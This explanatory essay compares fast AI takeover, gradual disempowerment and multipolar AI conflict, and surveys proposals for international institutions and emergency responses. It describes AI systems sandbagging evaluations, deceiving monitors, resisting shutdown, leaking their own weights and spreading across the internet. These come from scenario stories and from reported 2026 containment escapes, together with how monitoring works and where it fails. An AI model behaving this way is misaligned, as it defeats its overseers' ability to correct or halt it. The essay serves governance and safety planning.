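# What international coordination fast AI takeover, gradual loss of control and AI conflict between states would each require

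## What are the three catastrophe scenarios, and how do their demands differ?

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe means the steps that governments and the companies that build and run AI systems would have to take together across borders to prevent or limit a civilisation-scale disaster. Most writing on the subject concerns one of three disasters. In a *fast takeover*, one or more AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power within hours to months. In a *gradual loss of control*, also called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state over years as AI replaces them. In a *multipolar AI conflict*, the AI systems of rival states or firms clash, or drive their owners into conflict.

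None of the three catastrophes has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, crisis exercises and written scenarios. Written scenarios are useful, though they prove nothing about the future, because the writer has to specify when events happen, who finds out first and what those people can do about it. Anyone planning a joint response needs answers to the same questions.

### One sequence of events for each

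*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a fast takeover. By September 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4 to do AI research at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning training has given it goals other than the ones its developers intended, and it is designing its successor to serve Agent-4. Monitoring shows that copies of Agent-4 with random noise added do better on some alignment tasks, as if the intact copies were holding back. Probes of the model's internal activity also often detect signs of takeover and deception during unrelated work.

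A memo on these findings leaks to the New York Times in October. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on, because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In November OpenBrain starts using the successor, Agent-5, internally, and the US President passes up a Chinese offer of a pause treaty. December is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control. The AI doesn't kill people until mid-2030, when it uses biological weapons. People therefore have about three months between the first good evidence and their last chance to keep control, and for most of the time after that, life looks better than ever to most of them. In an alternative ending the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain questions isolated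 copies of Agent-4, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down.

The slow case has no such timetable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people to run. In the United States, labour receives around 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. In rough outline, their scenario begins with firms handing cognitive work to AI because their competitors do. Wages then shrink as a share of income, leaving households with less to spend. The state comes to rely on taxes from AI profits and needs fewer people as officials, police and soldiers. It begins to resemble a rentier state, one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Redistribution may keep everyone fed, but it also gives the state leverage over the people it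 feeds. Companies use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion, while elections continue and output keeps rising.

In this account, no AI system plots anything, and each may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but are no longer in control, from a harsher one, in which they cannot secure land, energy or food against AI competitors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual loss of control all assume that AI progress continues without interruption. If a crisis or technical plateau stopped it, the loss of control might end partway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic means of taking those decisions back. That seems right, and it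 means the central claim of the slow scenario can be tested by checking whether people still have those means.

The third scenario also comes from an AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It reuses the cast of *AI 2027* but makes the race closer and has Agent-4 resist its shutdown. Agent-4 helps guard OpenBrain's network, and in October 2027 it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The US government tests Agent-4, judges it more likely than not to be misaligned and orders its termination. On 5 November Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that Washington means to dominate them. More than a dozen, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse American inspections and start to run it.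 Governments trade cyberattacks. On 4 December, 29 days after the leak, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and negotiates a treaty to switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power.

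Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented that this pace felt a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic, but said such turns happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The story is also a mixed case, because a runaway system helps cause the conflict. A multipolar conflict could start without a runaway system if two obedient military systems misread each other.

### What "loss of control" covers

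The phrase "loss of control" now appears in law as well as research. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess the threat. Its scope therefore matters, and the main documents define it differently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. A footnote limits the discussion to *active* loss of control, excluding the *passive* kind, in which people's control weakens because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. With this limit, the definition covers a fast takeover but not the gradual scenario. It covers a multipolar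 conflict only in part, because it would include the escape of Agent-4 but not a war between states whose AI systems follow orders, however destructive.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same definition but draws the boundary elsewhere. It divides recoverable cases into adversarial ones, where a system works to undermine human control, and accidental ones, which arise from how systems and institutions interact. It classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, along with cases where many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both active undermining and passive ceding of control. Two governments could therefore agree to notify each other of any loss of control, and one could fail to report gradual cases because it doesn't think the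 term covers them.

### The three compared

| | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Hours to months after the first warning | Years, with no deadline that anyone can see | Months of build-up, then perhaps hours or days |
| **Visible event** | Possibly none; the system gains by hiding | None; ordinary statistics may look healthy | Yes, such as a strike or a cyberattack, but its author may be unclear |
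| **Adversary** | The AI system | Nobody; competition does the work | A rival state or firm, its AI, or an AI acting through it |
| **Who holds the evidence** | Mainly the developer | Employers, tax offices, platforms and ministries, each with a fragment | Armed forces, intelligence agencies and network owners |
| **Do rival states' interests align?** | On survival, yes; on who stops first, no | In the long run, yes; year by year each gains by automating faster | Mostly opposed, apart from a shared wish to avoid an unintended war |

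In every column of the evidence row, the body that would have to act does not already have the evidence it needs. AI developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that much of this never leaves the company. The same problem came up in a crisis exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Four groups playing the US President's senior security advisers each faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in game time they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Participants concluded that the government could see little of the agents' behaviour by itself and would depend on whoever owned or operated the affected networks. Many added that the people able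 to analyse such agents work mostly in private companies.

In all three scenarios, countries' interests differ, so a common danger does not produce a common policy. In *AI 2027*, China wants a pause when it is behind, and the United States refuses because it is ahead. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem. If some countries give up economic gains to keep people in charge, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose populations have the least say. Governments would have more time in the gradual scenario and could renegotiate many times if they noticed the problem, whereas OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* got a single vote.

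### Who expects which

The AI Futures Project regards a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb to superhuman AI, as highly plausible. It chose 2027 for its first story because the team then considered that the single most likely year for superhuman AI, though its median forecast was different. The researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on the slow route. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Critch states his figure as a personal belief, whereas the AI Futures Project has published supplements on takeoff speed and computing power that explain how it estimated its numbers, so outsiders can examine the steps.

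Surveys do not settle which scenario is most likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from 2021, asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One of the five was a war in which people deliberately use AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons. On average, the 75 who answered rated the scenarios about equally likely, but individual researchers held firm and conflicting opinions. The even average therefore reflects disagreement rather than a considered view that the scenarios are equally probable.

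More recent polls used different questions. In February 2026, 59 participants in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not distinguish between sudden and slow routes, and one commenter objected that the organisers' guest list selected heavily for people who already shared this outlook. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* drew on a much wider group and found that only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think a takeover has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something nearer.

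*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss of control scenarios only weakly plausible and warns that overestimating them could distract regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. It still supports continued monitoring as AI systems become more autonomous. This position affects how many resources to commit more than whether to prepare at all, and it favours preparations that need few resources and also reduce ordinary harms.

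### How one scenario becomes another

The detailed stories mix the three types. *AI 2027* begins as a fast takeover, but the vote to continue passes because of fear of a rival state. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then each exploit the arms race to become integrated into the armed forces. By 2029 AI has captured the institutions, and people hold sham jobs or live on a generous basic income. This closely resembles the end state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The order changes in the 2026 sequel, where an escape leads to a confrontation between states. The escaped system inflames that confrontation because frightened governments hand over more power.

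The influence also runs in the other direction. Kulveit and colleagues say geopolitical competition is one of the forces pushing states to automate their own functions. Paul Christiano, whom they cite, suggested in 2019 that a slow drift could end in sudden breakdowns. A country that had spent ten years handing its ministries to AI would also be badly placed to resist a fast takeover, since fewer people would remember how to run them without it.

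Waiting to see which scenario arrives is a problem because a takeover and a war may begin with the same kind of cyberattack. In the RAND exercise, participants could not tell during the first turn whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent was responsible, and they favoured mutually incompatible responses depending on which they blamed.

### Functions and institutions

A *coordination function* is a task that several states or organisations must carry out together, such as warning, halting, measuring or investigating. An institution is the body that carries it out, such as a treaty agency or a secure line between two ministries. The distinction matters because an institution can be vital in one scenario and unused in another.

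During a fast takeover, an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites, could use access to data centres to confirm that each country had halted the systems it promised to halt. The same inspectors would not detect gradual loss of control, because every data centre would be lawful and every model would be doing what its customers asked. The change would show up in payrolls, tax receipts and the way ministries reach decisions. A statistical agency might detect it through annual figures on AI's share of national income, but those figures would arrive long after a three-month takeover had finished. In a conflict between states, inspections might calm suspicions in quiet times, but in the hour after a drone strike the two governments would need a way to talk to each other.

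Bodies with similar names can also do different jobs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A government raising an alarm about a runaway model could not assume that every such institute was responsible for responding.

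In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats consider an "IAEA for AI", a joint research project and a pause. Engineers in both countries have already been working on enforcement technology. But neither government is convinced that it would expose cheating by the other, and both fear being seen to give in, so they do nothing.

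## Which functions do proposals for international AI institutions list, and which scenario do they assume?

The "IAEA for AI" that the diplomats in *AI 2027* fail to agree on is the most familiar of many proposals for an international AI body. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, covers 49 of them, dating up to about 2023. It sorts them into seven classes according to what the new body would do:

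- *Scientific consensus-building* gives governments an agreed account of the facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- *Political consensus-building and norm-setting* provides a forum where states can reach compromises and adopt informal rules. The G7 and G20 work this way.
- *Coordination of policy and regulation* brings national rules into line, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel.
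- *Enforcement of standards or restrictions* keeps a dangerous technology from being made or spread, using bans, licences, export controls and inspections. The IAEA is the usual model.
- *Stabilisation and emergency response* covers early warning and a coordinated reaction to shocks. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, does part of this for finance.
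- *International joint research* pools money and talent in one project, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN.
- *Distribution of benefits and access* gets a technology to people who would otherwise go without, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does.

One body can have several of these functions. The IAEA runs a nuclear fuel bank as well as inspections.

The review describes more than a dozen proposals under enforcement but only two under emergency response: an observatory to improve foresight about new technologies, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to keep AI from upsetting relations between states. The real gap is a little smaller, because some of the enforcement bodies would also handle emergencies. For example, the agency that the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposes would warn governments of emergencies and trace whoever was responsible for a "rogue" system. The reviewers also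 suggest a reason to doubt emergency bodies in general: countermeasures may come too late once a misaligned system is in use, a problem that would be especially serious in a three-month takeover.

### Standards, inspections and bans

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes four functions that an AI agency could take from its nuclear counterpart: setting safety standards, inspecting for compliance, preparing for emergencies and sharing information. He considers two threats, deliberate misuse (such as for biological weapons or cyberattacks) and AI that escapes human control. Among other tasks, inspectors would look for secret projects to build superhuman AI outside a jointly run laboratory. He doesn't discuss people gradually losing influence, or AI systems drawing two states into a war.

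Wasil acknowledges that the model has limits, since the IAEA has no power to punish. When it found Iran in breach of its obligations, it reported the country to the UN Security Council, and the resulting sanctions led to a nuclear deal that the United States abandoned in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Syria had Russia's support and the Security Council went no further. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, so an AI agency that relied on the council would have the least power over the two states it most needed to inspect.

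Trager and colleagues, whose plan the review summarises, would instead enforce standards through trade. Each state would set up its own AI regulator, and an International AI Organization would certify the states whose regulators met international standards. Certified countries would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones, and against any country whose supply chains contained AI from an uncertified one. Because national regulators would carry out the inspections, companies would have less reason to fear foreigners learning their secrets. The plan suits dangers that come from commercial developers neglecting safety. The review describes no emergency function for the organisation, and losing access to markets would do little to restrain a military programme that sells nothing.

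The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has a broader design. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, want governments to sign a general convention on aims and principles quickly and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. The first protocol would deal with weaponisation and loss of control. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

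1. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met global standards.
3. Riskier systems could exist only in an international joint laboratory.
4. Systems with unacceptable risk would be illegal everywhere until someone found a way to make them safe.

Five bodies would run this scheme: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, the laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. Emergency response is not among their listed functions. The scheme also sorts AI systems into tiers by assessing each one separately, so a harmless office assistant would belong in the first tier no matter how many ministries came to depend on it. People could therefore gradually lose control even if the scheme worked as intended.

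The strictest proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban. Its Executive Council would have 15 seats, including five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but a simple majority could approve an inspection and no member would have a veto.

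The main limits are on computing power. No one could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model further training above 10²³. Anyone planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it in advance, and the agency could refuse or pause it. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. The cluster limit makes the training cap harder to break in secret. At the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster of 16 chips running continuously would pass the reporting threshold in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

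The agency would also track AI chips from the factory onwards and control research into better training methods and more efficient chips. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was breaking the limits to build superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware and are intended as a last resort.

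The draft deals almost entirely with prevention. It has no article on what governments should do once a dangerous system has escaped. Its procedure for disputes between states gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. That might settle an argument about a suspicious data centre, but it would be far too slow during an exchange of cyberattacks. Protective Actions could even start a war. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but the target might be a data centre belonging to a non-member, which would have made no such promise.

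### Preparing for an emergency

Two other proposals give more weight to emergencies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. An international body would bring those authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that call for action.

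Under the statement, developers of the most capable models would also have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research into ways to check such claims, including those made by other states. The scientists name loss of control and malicious use as the threats. They see geopolitical rivalry as an obstacle to cooperation, but do not propose a way to handle a clash between rival states' AI systems.

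In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British policy institute, start from the premise that enforceable agreement is nearly impossible for now. In their view, the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights. They expect a crisis to change this and recommend preparing draft agreements in advance. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 2016 to amend to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were willing to agree on such an amendment.

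An "off-the-shelf" AI treaty would set its scope and main obligations in advance but be divided into modules, so that governments could use the parts that fitted the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues would add agreed red lines, formal crisis powers for national AI safety institutes, shutdown switches, cross-border teams of experts, diplomatic back-channels and joint investigations into who or what caused the crisis.

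This plan depends on the right kind of crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues draw on the 2008 financial crash, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic to conclude that lasting agreements are most likely when the problem is undeniable, the major powers suffer equally, experts have recognised authority, and some mechanisms for cooperation already exist. Each of the three AI catastrophes fails to meet at least one of these conditions. If an AI system hides its takeover, there may be no undeniable event until it is too late. In a conflict between states, the harm is unequal and each side can blame the other, as governments did over COVID-19. Gradual loss of control has no triggering event, and its nearest parallel in the Chatham House paper is climate change, where governments' commitments still fall short of what the problem requires. The off-the-shelf tools look best suited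 to a smaller accident that frightens every major power and leaves them all able to act.

### Where the proposals cluster

Some narrower proposals cover functions that these plans omit. According to the review's summary, Kemp and colleagues want a scientific panel to track AI's progress, use and effects, with a full assessment every three years. Mulgan and colleagues propose an observatory with a standard database of incidents, a register of important AI systems and working groups on how AI affects critical areas of life. Chesterman's agency would forbid weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Scharre and colleagues suggest an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement to reduce accidental escalation between armed forces. Stafford and Trager would have the leading AI power share its technology, so that countries far behind have less reason to race.

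Outside the review, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which has more than 300 prominent supporters, asks for international limits on unacceptable AI risks. The dangers it lists include mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and engineered pandemics.

| Function | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific assessment** | Cass-Beggs and colleagues; IDAIS | Kemp and colleagues; Mulgan and colleagues | None |
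| **Norms and red lines** | IDAIS; Wilkinson and colleagues | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*; Cass-Beggs and colleagues (possible later protocols) | Wilkinson and colleagues; Cass-Beggs and colleagues (possible later protocol) |
| **Common standards** | Cass-Beggs and colleagues; IDAIS; Trager and colleagues; Wasil | None | None |
| **Monitoring and enforcement** | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*; Cass-Beggs and colleagues; IDAIS (in time); Trager and colleagues; Wasil; Wilkinson and colleagues | None | Chesterman |
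| **Emergency response** | IDAIS; Wasil; Wilkinson and colleagues | None | Scharre and colleagues; Wilkinson and colleagues |
| **Joint research** | Cass-Beggs and colleagues; IDAIS | None | None |
| **Sharing benefits** | None | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Stafford and Trager |

The cell for monitoring and enforcement against a fast takeover contains the most proposals, and the review's other proposals would add to it. Conflict has fewer entries, mostly about agreements between a few states. According to the review, proposals for building trust between armed forces generally do not include an institution to run them.

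Some placements are debatable because most proposals in the takeover column also address misuse by people, and joint research can have motives that fit no column. For instance, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a blueprint for multinational AI development out of concern that a few players hold most of the capability and that this threatens other states' sovereignty and security.

### Is gradual loss of control neglected?

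Four of the seven cells for gradual loss of control are empty, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the problem in a footnote, where they say that humans might be "gradually and systematically outcompeted" by AI that does their jobs faster and more cheaply. They set it aside to focus on weaponisation and sudden loss of control, which they consider clearer. Their list of possible later protocols still includes preventing concentrations of power, protecting freedom of thought from highly persuasive AI, and sharing the gains from automation. They also ask when humanity should hand oversight of critical systems to AI, which is close to the central question in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

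Other proposals would produce useful evidence. Kemp and colleagues want a panel to report on AI's effects as well as its abilities. IDAIS suggests that monitoring after a model's release could include reports on where AI has become part of critical systems. A government that compiled such reports every year would at least know which of its functions no longer worked without AI.

None of these proposals makes anyone responsible for acting on the evidence. Suppose an observatory found that a dozen governments could no longer run their tax systems without AI. Inspectors would have no violation to investigate, because every system would be legal, and crisis teams would have no reason to meet. Benefit-sharing comes closest to a remedy, but it addresses income more than control and, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, can increase the state's leverage.

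MIRI's draft treaty might incidentally help prevent gradual loss of control, because it would hold back the steady AI progress which that scenario assumes. But employers and ministries could keep replacing people with the models they already had.

The proposals therefore fall short more in responding to gradual loss of control than in recognizing it. The size of this gap is uncertain because the proposals are a small sample and most of them came before Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument at length in 2025. The Chatham House paper came later and mentions that advanced AI could weaken institutions, but it plans for a sudden failure of systems that people have come to depend on. Dependence that grows gradually without any such failure would not trigger its plan.

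### What governments signed and asked for in 2026

Governments have so far accepted much less than these proposals would require. On 9 November 2026, a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration on the most advanced AI models. Its signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

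The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains three main commitments. First, the signatories will work towards a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and will publish non-sensitive findings. Second, they accept that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role, and developers promise mechanisms to shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The third commitment covers information-sharing and early warning about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", but its wording is cautious. The signatories recognise the value of sharing such information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

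Lists of the signatories differ. The Government.nl list has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Even a binding version with the same signatories would not have covered the United States and China, whose rivalry drives both *AI 2027* and its sequel.

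President Donald Trump had taken a different approach in September, when he and technology executives reached an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries begin by agreeing on safety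 measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Summit participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

Guterres gave more attention to conflict when he addressed the Security Council the next day. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he calls the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeats his request for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. He also warns that AI-driven falsehoods are weakening trust in institutions, which is one part of gradual loss of control. The Paris Call deals mainly with misuse and with models that escape control, and does not cover military AI or people's growing dependence on AI.

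Guterres can urge states to negotiate but cannot oblige them to. Even if they agreed on a framework within a year, the history of the IAEA suggests that it might leave much unfinished. The agency began work in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the protocol that strengthened its inspectors' powers came only in 1997.

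## What would states have to do together to stop a fast takeover?

A government that learned that a system like Agent-4 was copying itself abroad would have to rely on whatever arrangements already existed, because it would not have the decades that the IAEA had to develop. Someone would have to detect the escape, check that the alarm was real, get permission to act and alert other governments. Operators in several countries would then have to halt the system, and specialists would have to remove what was left of it before anyone could safely turn the affected computers back on.

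Halting a model can go wrong even when one company controls everything. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

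### Detecting an escape and checking the alarm

The developer will usually have the first evidence, because it can see the model's internal activity and the commands it runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors, so a company in a close race has a reason to monitor less.

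Other countries can't rely on every developer to watch for the same things. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anyone can modify and run an open-source model with little oversight, so there may be no developer watching. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, agreed detection criteria, standard benchmarks and government tracking of computing resources.

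A common scale for warning signs would also help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting at 0, where nobody has seen any indicators in research, testing or real use. If two governments used the same levels, both would understand what a rise from one to the next meant. People might still fail to act on the warnings, though. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later concluded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

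Verification means finding out whether the alert is real, which system caused it, where that system is running and what it can reach. Investigators need logs that the system could not have altered and a way to examine the model without letting it out again. The developer has both, so a government that wants to check for itself needs technical staff with the right to see them at any hour. Investigators also need a rule for what to do if they are still unsure when time runs out. OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to show conclusively that a top-priority alert is false, and otherwise expects them to pause the activity. Pausing without proof of danger suits a training run, which a company can resume later at some expense, but switching off a country's internet on the same basis would be reckless.

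### Deciding on a response

The more a response would cost, the stronger the evidence states should need before ordering it. As a rough rule, a halt is worth ordering when the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by the damage the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of the halt. As an invented example, suppose an escape would cause $10 billion of damage. A $1 million pause that prevented all of it would be worth ordering if the probability were above one in 10,000, while a $5 billion network shutdown would need a probability above one in two. This rule is close to Gruetzemacher's proposal that the threshold for each kind of containment should roughly match the damage the containment itself would do.

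Gruetzemacher divides responses into two kinds. *Circuit-breakers* are automatic, set up in advance and designed to reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. Circuit-breakers rest on the assumption that events are moving too quickly or are too tightly linked, and that a pause will calm them. *Escalatory measures* are deliberate steps against an opponent that adapts. Officials authorise them at progressively higher levels and keep each one in place until they have confirmed that it worked. He takes the idea of a ladder from nuclear strategy, but uses it more to keep the response proportionate than to signal resolve.

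He also sorts incidents into three classes according to how much infrastructure the response would have to restrict:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Circuit-breakers | Escalatory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Local action, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
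| **1** | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response |
| **2** | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

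The bottom row needs caution. Gruetzemacher lists international circuit-breakers in Class 2 but also says that automatic triggers generally don't suit this class, because a false alarm could cut power and networks, disrupting food, water and medical care for billions of people. He makes an exception for when people can no longer carry out containment themselves, but even then he wants extreme thresholds. For a fast takeover, it would be sensible to automate the local halts in Class 0 and require human decisions for anything that affects the public.

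His proposal to manage gradual disempowerment with circuit-breakers, like other accidental losses of control, is harder to defend. He is right that there is no adversary, so an escalation ladder would have no target. But a circuit-breaker has to trip at a particular moment, and it works only if the system can run normally after a reset. The slow case, which he calls "slow capture", meets neither condition. If nobody left in a tax office can assess a return, switching off its AI stops tax collection, and switching it back on restores the dependence. Gradual disempowerment fits better under what he calls resilience, which includes keeping institutions able to function through a shutdown. A scheduled disconnection could still be a useful drill, because it would show which offices could manage without AI.

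Governments also have to decide in advance which incidents are theirs to handle. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, separate three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A *deviation* causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. An international response plan would be for bounded loss of control, since a company can usually deal with a deviation and nobody would be left to respond to strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition, officials may raise the alarm over minor events and make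 people sceptical of the next warning.

One proposal is for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact, which most officials do not have now. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in companies' published safety frameworks. They want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them. In the United States, a Kill Switch Act was before Congress in August 2026, according to Forkast. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the general emergency system that China already has. The country's emergency law divides the work into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a standards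 committee has issued guidance for AI services with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. But existing Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to commit in advance to particular safety measures they will take if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

### Reaching the other government

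Once officials in one country decide to act, they need to reach someone abroad who is on duty, can act too, has technical help and knows what the warning means. China's four severity levels, Gruetzemacher's three classes and Apollo's three degrees don't match, and an official in Beijing could reasonably read an American "Class 1" as either the mildest level or the worst. A table converting each country's levels into the others' would take very little work to prepare.

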